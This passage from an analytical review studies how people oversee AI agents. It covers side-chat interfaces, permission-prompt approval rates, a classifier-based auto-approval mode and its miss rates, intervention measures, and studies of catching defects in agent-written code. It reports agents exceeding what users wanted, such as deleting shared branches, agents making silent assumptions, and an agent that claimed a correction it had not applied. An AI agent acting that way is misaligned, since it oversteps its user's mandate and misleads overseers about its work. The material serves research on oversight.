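Pu and colleagues built Sidecar as a browser extension that appears in the same tab as the agent. It has access to the conversation, the agent's visible reasoning, its code or images, and the message the user is still typing. While the agent works, the user can ask Sidecar why the agent chose a certain method, or try out ideas for the next step. Sidecar can draft a request in the agent's message box, but only the user can send it, and Sidecar cannot edit the agent's files.

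Two short lists appear below the chat. The first contains decisions the agent has made that the user never specified. If the task is to build a website for a potluck dinner, for example, the agent may have chosen a formula for the number of dishes per guest. The second contains suggested directions to explore, such as tracking allergies. Each entry expands into a card that shows what it refers to, such as the code with the formula. For the manager, the first list might show that the agent has subtracted returned goods from sales. She could correct this in her next message, or stop the run if much of the report depends on it.

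The interviewees wanted help they could ignore. One predicted that prominent suggestions would make him think "don't tell me what to do". In an early version of Sidecar, whole cards that appeared during waits and disappeared afterwards attracted too much attention. In the final version, the lists stay in place and only their text changes. Sidecar adds more suggestions as a wait gets longer, and adds none while the user is typing to the agent. The team also tried using a language model to predict how long each wait would last, but its predictions were not accurate enough and tended to overestimate the wait. Participants repeatedly asked for an estimate, and a reliable one might help people decide whether to stay.

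Commercial agents already have simpler versions of the side chat. Anthropic's Claude Code has a /btw command for asking a side question during a task without adding it to the conversation history. OpenClaw's *BTW side questions* describes a copy of that command for OpenClaw, an agent people can message through WhatsApp or Telegram. It also describes a separate side chat that is read-only, like Sidecar. The /btw command helps users who already know what to ask, while Sidecar's list of decisions is meant for choices they haven't thought to ask about.

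### Sixteen people and 119 waits

To test Sidecar, Pu and colleagues recruited 16 people at a large technology company. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools. Each person did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one with only the ordinary agent, in varied order. Comparing people with themselves reduces the effect of individual differences, which matters in such a small group. The researchers deliberately left the tasks vague and told participants to do whatever they normally would while waiting.

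The 119 waits were about equally long with and without Sidecar, with medians of 72 and 76 seconds. Participants spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs when they had only the agent, and 13% when they had Sidecar. They left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in 7 of 63 with it. These figures are better evidence than people's impressions, but a participant who stayed in the tab and picked up his phone counted as present, and the percentages leave out time in programs other than the browser.

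Participants also rated both conditions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the median for some of the eleven questions.

| Question | Agent alone | With Sidecar | Significant after correction for eleven questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted away from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| I made more progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
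| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| I spotted decisions by the AI that went beyond my request | 5.0 | 6.0 | No |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | No |

The last two questions matter most for control, and the difference on both could easily be due to chance. The claim that people noticed more gaps in their own instructions therefore depends on the interviews, which are quite specific. One participant found "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about." Six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. A participant who was building a game said that with Sidecar he saw what kind of game it was in time to intervene, but without it he didn't understand what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared. Sidecar probably helps some people specify and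 correct their requests, but the survey is too small to show how common this is.

Fourteen of the sixteen participants typed in the side chat, and participants opened 45 of the 112 suggestions. They moved 28 pieces of text from Sidecar into the agent's message box and sent half of them without changes. Some suggestions were useful even when they were wrong. One participant rejected a list of personality traits for the dogs in a restaurant video, but reading it reminded her to end the video with a shot of the restaurant's logo.

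The suggestions demanded more mental effort. Participants didn't mind thinking harder about the task itself, but they also had to interpret each suggestion and relate it to what the agent was doing. One was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but the next suggestion would arrive while he was still following up the last, and he ended up in a loop of thinking ahead. A designer who couldn't program got questions about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent, when she would rather have known where it got the font. Participants felt they had made more progress, but the ratings for frustration and for success at the task hardly differed between the two conditions. The researchers report no independent judgment of whether the videos and web tools were better.

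Many participants also said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. This may be sensible, since the interviewees had found such traces hard to read. But a second model, a small language model chosen for speed, then selects what users look at. If it leaves out a decision, a user who reads only the list will probably miss it.

The sessions lasted an hour, and five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. People were still learning the interface, which may have increased the effort, and nothing important depended on their videos. The study tested Sidecar as a whole, so it can't show whether the chat or the suggestions produced the benefit. Some of the benefit may have come from having something to look at. Without Sidecar, people switched away much more in the video task, where the agent showed little more than a spinner, than in the web task,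 where they could watch the code appear.

### Whether the person may leave

In Cleo, the agent adapts to the person's edits without asking her. This is quick, but she may redirect the agent unintentionally by making an ordinary change to her own design. Sidecar offers suggestions unasked but doesn't change the agent's work until she sends a message, so a manager with a sensitive report might prefer it. A designer who wants to move a heading by a few pixels would find it slow to write a message.

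Sidecar also adds more to the screen than Cleo does. A designer working with Cleo looks at the canvas she would be using anyway. A Sidecar user has the agent's chat, the side chat and two changing lists, which may partly explain the higher mental demand. The researchers did not measure mental demand for Cleo, so it may be tiring for other reasons.

People can step away from either design. Cleo's users did so for the whole run in 76 of the 255 turns. Sidecar's users can minimize the window or ignore it. They explicitly dismissed only five suggestions, mostly because they felt no need to respond to the rest. But Sidecar is useful mainly to people who stay in the tab, and it does little for someone running several agents at once, as four participants described doing.

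Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed *Sidekick* for people who turn to other work while an agent runs. It puts a small window over whatever the user is working on, with a one-sentence status and a color that changes from green to yellow, orange and red as the agent's errors accumulate. At red, it pauses the agent. When the user returns to the agent's task, Sidekick summarizes what happened, in speech or text. Thirty people tested it by solving arithmetic problems while an agent filled in spreadsheets. They did better overall with Sidekick than when they worked alone or had text updates in a chat or a corner of the screen. The gain came from the spreadsheets, and their arithmetic did not get worse.

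This suggests that sparing people the need to check on the agent may be enough to reduce the burden of switching, even without keeping them in the agent's tab. The color's reliability depends on the error detection, though. A second model compares screenshots from before and after each action, and the window turns yellow only after more than three errors in a row. If an agent smoothly fills a column with last year's figures, the window could stay green throughout.

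A person who leaves may also want to rest. One person Pu and colleagues interviewed said that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system." The paper also cites research in which people spent about 60% of everyday waiting time on leisure, and studies in which short breaks helped people stay well and attentive. The team treats ignoring Sidecar as a legitimate choice. Yet in the study's main behavioral result, time away from the tab counts as a problem, and this measure can't distinguish a useful break from a distraction.

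Many of the waits without Sidecar were not good breaks. Ten of the sixteen participants were not quite happy with how they had spent them. One, who had looked at messages and gone shopping, described it all as "stress or noise". A wait is more restful if the person can stop thinking about the agent. That requires a dependable signal when the agent needs input, and a late answer must do no harm.

Someone who starts fifty runs a day, with waits of about 75 seconds, spends roughly an hour waiting. If every wait came with suggestions to consider, that hour would become additional work, and participants rated working this way twice as mentally demanding as waiting with the agent alone. Only a study over weeks, in which people do their own tasks, could show whether they get more done or are just more tired by the evening.

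## When people approve, interrupt or take over

The people who tested Cleo and Sidecar spent an hour or two with an unfamiliar tool. Companies that sell agents have records of millions of ordinary sessions, in which people do their own work and get used to the agent over months. The most detailed published records are about programming, and several cover only Anthropic's Claude Code.

Claude Code shows a permission prompt when it needs approval, for instance to run a command that deletes a folder. The user can accept or reject the request, tell Claude Code to stop asking about that kind of command, or turn on full auto-approve, which lets it run without manual approval.

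### Approval and interruption with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users both auto-approve and interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

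Anthropic explains both trends as a change of strategy. Users who approve every step can reject a bad one at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt, but once they turn the prompts off, they have to step in during the run. The company takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, and concludes that people need to be able to intervene when it matters but don't need to approve every action. It advises governments against requiring such approval because it expects the requirement to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

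The figures fit this explanation, but they don't show whether users were watching closely or doing something else during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default settings pushed beginners towards manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from beginners in general, since those who disliked the tool have probably stopped using it.

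Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. In 5%, they changed the requirements.

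Most turns are also too short for much supervision. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, although by early January the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. People seem to be less involved in harder work. In software that other companies build on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

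An independent record suggests that people mostly correct an agent after it has finished. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. But after about 46% of prompts, they corrected the result, rejected it or reported that it had failed. They did so about as often even when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

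The two records differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. They call the difference surprising and don't explain it. Programmers who publish their logs are early adopters and may write clearer requests, or the two teams may have counted questions differently. If the lower figure is typical, users can't rely on the agent to ask when it needs their input.

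### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A figure this high doesn't show whether anyone reads the prompts. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 30 are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 commands at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the bad ones. To tell these two reviewers apart, researchers need to know which commands were bad and compare how often users rejected bad and harmless ones. It would also help to know whether people take longer over risky commands, and whether they become more careful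 after the agent makes a mistake.

In one published test of this kind, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

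The decline suggests habit, because the command was no less dangerous late in the session. But the testers were working in a practice environment, and people might take more care with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product, and it chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous.

People who don't read the prompts may still be right to trust the agent, depending on how often it proposes something dangerous and how much harm would follow. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read, the user spends about 83 minutes reading for every dangerous command she could catch. That time is well spent if it prevents the deletion of a customer database, but not if it only saves a scratch file. The results from the planted commands show that approval was a poor check, but they don't measure how often real users needed one.

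Anthropic reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. The gap in rejection rates shows that people will say no when a question comes up rarely and concerns something they have an opinion about. It doesn't prove that they neglect commands, since plans may be wrong more often.

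### Leaving approval to a second model

By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It became the default on August 14 for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

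In the design Anthropic describes, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the second model, called a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. The classifier flags suspicious actions in a quick first check, then reasons about them in a slower second one. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

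Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent finds some on the shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier should block the deletion because it is irreversible and the user's vague request may have covered only the copies on her own machine.

In early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. It has to infer what the user meant from a few words, such as whether "clean up" included the shared server.

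In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had let through, so having both review every command would have raised the total only to 943. Auto mode also seems to do better in real sessions, though the evidence is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who work on sensitive systems may be more likely to keep manual approval.

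Auto mode is therefore probably an improvement for someone who clicks yes without reading. For someone who reads every command, Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression", and the company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode also checks only for certain kinds of harm, such as destroying data or sending it to outsiders, so it isn't designed to catch an agent misreading a date column. Programmers can usually reverse an unwanted edit with version control, which keeps earlier versions of every file, but the manager's folder of spreadsheets may not have it.

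### Measuring how people take over

Approval rates and interruption counts don't show whether the person then fixes one detail and lets the agent continue, or finishes the job herself. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) defines four measures that capture this. It counts an intervention as an unbroken run of steps, such as clicks or typed entries, that the person takes herself, so spoken or written corrections don't count.

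Suppose the manager asks a web agent to book a hotel for visiting board members. The agent takes eight steps and picks the wrong week. The manager enters the two correct dates herself in steps 9 and 10. After the agent takes twelve more steps, she enters the payment details in step 23 and confirms the booking in step 24. The session has 20 agent steps and 4 human steps.

| Measure | Definition | The manager's session |
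|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Interventions divided by all steps | 2 / 24 = 0.08 |
| Intensity | Human steps divided by agent steps | 4 / 20 = 0.20 |
| Position | Average position of the human steps, from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end | (9 + 10 + 23 + 24) / (4 × 24) = 0.69 |
| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |

Guo and colleagues calculate each measure over all of a person's sessions. No single measure would describe the manager's session well. If she had intervened four times for one step each, the intensity would still be 0.20, but the frequency would double to 0.17. The position of 0.69 also falls at a point where she did nothing, because it averages a correction before the middle with a payment at the end.

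The researchers recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each, for a total of 400 sessions. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, such as comparing the mileage of two used cars, and people chose the rest themselves. The agent highlighted each proposed step in the browser, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. On the shared tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person 1.6. People stepped in less on the tasks they had chosen, averaging 0.9 steps to the agent's 6.1. The paper's introduction gives a total of 1,476 human steps, but these averages imply only about 500, so its figures for how much people intervened may be unreliable.

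People took over to correct errors, to get past pages the agent couldn't handle, and to enforce preferences. Some of those preferences only became clear during the run. For example, a user who asks for toothpaste may not realize the brand matters until the agent is about to choose one. An approval prompt at the start would not have caught this, because the request matched what the user had in mind at the time.

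Guo and colleagues used the four measures to sort the participants into four groups. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users stepped in often and for many steps, also fairly late, but sometimes returned control. "Collaborative" users made short, early corrections and consistently let the agent continue. "Hands-off" users hardly stepped in at all. The sorting method requires researchers to set the number of groups in advance, so the result is not evidence that there are four kinds of user. The groups are best read as a description of these 20 participants, who were all aged between 20 and 30 and familiar with agents.

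### An agent that predicts its user

If people have consistent habits, an agent might learn when to stop and ask. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict, before each step, whether the user was about to intervene. The models received the session so far, the current web page and the agent's proposed step. Because users intervened in only about one step in seven, a model that always predicts "no" is right 85.3% of the time but is useless, since it never identifies when the agent should stop.

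The best trained model, a version of Google's Gemma, was also right 85.3% of the time, though it did find some interventions. Going by the published rates, it predicted 16 interventions in 251 test steps, of which eight were correct, and missed 29 others. Training raised the models' accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as a percentage improvement. Before training, they were right less than a quarter of the time. On the researchers' own timing score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes false alarms long before a real intervention, the trained Gemma scored 0.303 and Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training, scored 0.293.

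People still liked an agent with such a predictor. Sixteen participants used one that asked for help only when it expected an intervention. Across six questions, they rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the earlier agent. Only four people had used both versions, and nobody used them side by side. Participants may also have liked the new version mainly because it asked less often. Comparing it with an agent that asks equally rarely, but at random moments, would show whether the timing mattered.

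The model learns when people step in, which may not be when they should. The researchers left hands-off users out of the training because they never intervened. A model trained on such a person would learn never to ask, even if he had merely stopped looking. An agent would learn the same thing from someone who approves every permission prompt out of habit. A predictor can save people unnecessary questions, but it can't correct for their inattention unless its training also includes the cases they missed.

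### Correcting an agent in the middle of a task

A well-timed intervention helps only if the agent can use the new information. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 tasks on websites built to imitate real ones, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. For each task, a language model wrote an altered first request and a later message correcting it, and the researchers checked the messages by hand. The correction arrived after about 60% of the actions the agent needed for the altered request, and the agent continued from the page it had reached.

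The messages came in three kinds. An addition supplies a missing detail, such as that a hotel must have parking. A revision corrects a mistake, such as the wrong month. A retraction drops a condition, such as that the hotel must be near the station. Judging by Anthropic's list of reasons for interruptions, additions and revisions are probably more common in practice than real changes of mind.

The table shows the share of tasks each model completed as finally intended, calculated from the paper's counts. Figures in parentheses are for runs in which the message never arrived.

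| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

All six models were able to use corrections to some extent. Revisions made the largest difference, since an agent that keeps looking up the wrong month is very unlikely to succeed. But even the best model failed almost half the tasks after a single clear message. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

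Some of the failures have nothing to do with the interruption. Zou and colleagues did not run the same tasks with the complete request from the start, so we can't tell from the table how many the models would have failed anyway. A second experiment gives a hint by spreading the necessary information over three messages while keeping the same final goals. Opus then completed 42% of the tasks, noticeably fewer than with one message. DeepSeek and Mistral also did worse, while Sonnet and Haiku did about as well as before. Receiving the request in pieces therefore seems to hurt only some models.

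Opus did better when it was interrupted later, although a later interruption might be expected to do more damage because the agent has more to undo. It completed 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. The researchers report that smaller models did worse when interrupted later, but their table lists the same results for Haiku as for DeepSeek at three of the four points, which is almost certainly a copying error.

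After an addition, the models took at most one action more or fewer than in runs without the message, but Haiku wrote 44% more tokens on average and Opus wrote 8% more. Haiku's largest increases came in tasks it failed both with and without the message, so the user would have paid for a lot of extra reasoning that didn't complete the task. Revisions and retractions often made runs shorter, because the agent stopped pursuing a mistaken or overly narrow request. Opus needed about 20 actions without a retraction and 12 with one. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, so an agent that is still struggling long after a correction probably won't recover.

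In one recorded failure, the agent noted a user's correction but did not act on it. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University and had already entered a starting point on the map when the user told it to start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. It left the old starting point in the form and reported the times for the old route. In a successful run, it changed the field, had the map recalculate the routes and only then answered.

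A stop button would have given this user very little control. She could have stopped the agent at the right moment, told it exactly what was wrong, and still received the old answer in a reply that seemed to include her correction. The voice models that stopped promptly but lost the speaker's changes failed in a similar way. If the manager tells her agent not to subtract returned goods, it has to recalculate every total and redraw every chart that this affects, as well as change the sentence that mentions returns.

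She could also abandon the run and start again with a complete request. She would lose the work already done, but no old totals would be left behind. Every day, users have to choose between restarting and correcting an agent midway, but the benchmark can't show which is better without runs that begin with the full request.

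## Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

A user can correct an agent only after noticing that something is wrong. Records of approvals and interruptions reveal little about how often people notice, because the records seldom show whether the agent's work was right. In two experiments from 2026, researchers gave people an agent's work and knew in advance which parts were faulty. A third experiment tested whether programmers who use AI while learning a new tool still learn enough to find such faults.

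### Code that passed its checks

After their interviews about everyday AI use, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least the basics of Python programming. Each person did six short tasks that a gym's software might need, such as adding up members' charges or building a waiting list. A coding agent wrote the code. Participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They also had to run automatic checks, and could move on once the code passed and they were satisfied with it. The researchers warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

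The researchers chose the quality of the agent's code in advance. In two of the six tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, an error the available checks don't reveal. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions turned out, and then did another three.

People found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, where one result is missing. Overall, about six in ten silent defects remained.

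One task was to write a program that calculates each member's balance by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code also ignored refunds. This table uses invented amounts to show which tests would expose the error.

| Test | Correct balance | Balance from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
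| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The second test looks thorough because it covers one of the special cases in the instructions, but only the third reveals the defect. A participant who ran the third test still had to realize that $50 was wrong, change how the code handled refunds, and test the code again. Participants could also find the defect by reading the code. Nine of the 12 people who received this version of the task resolved the defect.

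Only one of 12 participants resolved the defect in a task about room timetables. The program was supposed to merge overlapping classes, but the agent's code also merged back-to-back ones, so a class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven became a single class from nine to eleven. To notice this by testing, a participant had to try two classes where one started exactly when the other ended. This defect was harder to find than the one in the balances task, but participants were almost as confident in the finished code. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence at 4.1 on average for the timetable and 4.5 for the balances.

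### Feeling careful and finding the error

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. The researchers measured it by asking participants after each task how confident they were in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it. Behavioral oversight is what people visibly do to check the work, such as rereading the requirements, running their own tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight requires the person to find the defect and fix it.

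The three often came apart. This table compares the silent defects that participants resolved with those they missed.

| Measure | Resolved | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first round (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the second round (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Thoroughness (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |

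Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed the defect. They rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. So if a manager asks an employee whether he is sure about a report an agent wrote, she may learn very little from his answer.

People judged their thoroughness somewhat better, at least when the researchers compared each person's own ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But they gave these ratings after each task, when having found an error was a good reason to think they had checked well. The ratings therefore don't show that people could have sensed beforehand that their checking was too superficial.

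The difference in time is also hard to interpret. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the code, which people who missed the defect never had to do. People could also spend longer on a harder task and still do worse. Participants averaged 6.1 minutes on the member balances, where they did best, and 8.7 minutes on the timetable, where they did worst. Telling people to spend longer would not necessarily help them think of the right test.

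The long stretches without typing are consistent with people reading or thinking, although the logs don't record what they were thinking about. Participants wore smart glasses and a sports watch throughout, but their eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful checks from unsuccessful ones. Software would therefore have little basis for detecting inattention from these signals.

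Most failures came despite some checking. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 tasks, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks, they examined something that could plausibly go wrong given the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They recognized it as a defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They resolved two more in other ways, bringing the total resolved to 28.

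The largest losses came before participants had any relevant evidence, because they didn't know what to test. Asking the agent for tests didn't necessarily solve this, since someone who doesn't understand what the tests cover may overlook what they leave out. But five times, people had the evidence on the screen and didn't see what it meant. The manager could make the same mistake with a report that counts returned goods as sales. She might confirm that every total matches the spreadsheets without asking whether the spreadsheets include returns.

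In the second round, participants checked beyond the required tests about as often as before, but they recognized the defect in 19 of 35 tasks, up from 11 of 36. Seeing their earlier results may have taught them what kind of error to look for. One participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone saw their results, leaving no comparison group. Outside an experiment, people rarely receive a list of the errors they just missed.

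There are other reasons the rates may not carry over to everyday work. Two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is usually right. On the other hand, nothing important depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more if it had. The tasks were also short, and a large software project has many more places where an error could go unnoticed.

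### The task after a visible failure

Some people in the earlier interviews said that an obvious mistake had made them check more carefully. One said that getting a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it." Dissanayake and colleagues could look for this effect in the experiment because the order of the tasks varied between participants.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly brings back people's attention and that a single success may be enough to restore their trust.

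This would be an important finding, but the evidence is thin. The 24 tasks came from twelve people and the 11 tasks from six. Success rates on the six distinct tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, and only two of those tasks appeared in both groups, so one group may have had harder defects to find. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average success rate, but they estimated each average from only 11 or 12 attempts.

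The published figures don't quite agree either. According to the paper, participants resolved 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure in the same round. That would be 14 of 35, but the detailed comparison shows only 13, with 12 in the larger group and 1 in the smaller. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles from 9% to 18%.

Fading attention also doesn't fully explain such a low rate. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round resolved 14 of 36 silent defects, or 39%. If the benefit of seeing a failure had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level. Participants may have trusted the agent more after seeing it recover than they had at the start, but chance and differences between the tasks are at least as plausible. The researchers describe the result as suggestive.

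### A checklist for an agent's work

Since many of these programmers ran tests that could not expose the error, an interface might help by pointing people to what they should check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to do this using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that searches websites and fills in forms for a user. The agent records its plan, each action and its reasons in text, with screenshots of the pages it visited.

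Twelve employees of a large technology company first used the ordinary version. One of their tasks was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The result was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of them, the agent estimated the youth price after failing to find it, and only three people noticed. Only two noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The record contained a lot of information, but many participants found it repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

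The researchers then designed three summaries and showed them to twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. The Flowchart diagrammed the agent's steps. The Citation design gave a short written explanation with links to relevant screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants saw finished tasks and had to decide whether the answers were correct.

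When the answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time with the Flowchart, 52% with the Citation and 65% with the Specification. But each design was tested on different tasks with only two wrong answers, so the order could reflect how obvious those errors were. People's explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's approach seemed reasonable. A diagram of sensible steps encourages that conclusion, but an agent can look up a ticket price on the right website and still choose the wrong day. Some people felt lost without any account of the process, though, and those using the Specification consulted the full record most often.

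The final design therefore combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record. A green check mark, yellow question mark or red X beside each requirement showed whether the agent had met it, found too little information or contradicted it. Clicking an entry took the user to the relevant passage and screenshot, with the important parts highlighted. The list of assumptions resembles Sidecar's list of decisions the user never specified, but here people saw it after the agent had finished.

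Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary record and four with the new design. Half the answers in each condition were wrong. Participants could search the web themselves and had about five minutes per answer. The number of wrong answers they caught in each condition can be calculated from the averages in the paper.

| Result | Ordinary record | New design |
|---|---|---|
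| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after rightly accepting an answer (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with the ordinary record as with the new design. The two additional correct judgments came from people accepting correct answers that others had rejected. The study was too small to rule out a real improvement or decline, but it provides no evidence that the new design helped people find more errors.

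It probably did help them find errors faster, by about 40 seconds. The links spared people from searching through a long record, and the highlights drew attention to small details on crowded web pages. Even this result is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval includes zero difference. The interval also seems to have been calculated as if every answer were independent, although each person gave several, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

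The change in confidence may be a bigger problem. With the ordinary record, people were on average 1.4 points less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so a cautious user could have treated doubt as a reason to check again. With the new design, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong. The confidence interval for the increase after missed errors only just excludes zero, so a larger study might find a much smaller effect.

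The way the researchers filled in the checklist may explain why it reassured people without making them more accurate. They wrote the entries by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still received a green check mark. A user might read that mark as independent confirmation, when it only showed that the agent claimed to have met the requirement. The manager would face the same problem if her report had a check mark beside "all regions counted once" and the agent had not noticed its own double counting.

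Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the check marks may have caused the increase in confidence, but they did not test a version without them. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Some still accepted answers because the plan, or now the requirements and assumptions, seemed sensible. Many worked through the task themselves in the browser, which may have made the two conditions more alike than in ordinary use. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

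A checklist would be more useful if its marks came from something other than the agent's own account. For example, a separate program could recalculate a total from the original files. That works for arithmetic, but a program can't tell whether the family wants guest passes or the board wants returned goods listed separately. People in these studies changed their minds about such things as they saw results. One person noticed that the agent had found only five of the six matching recipes on a website and decided that was good enough.

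### Learning a new tool with and without AI

People who don't know how something works will struggle to judge it, even if an interface presents it well. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study conducted at Anthropic, examines whether people gain that knowledge when AI helps them with unfamiliar work.

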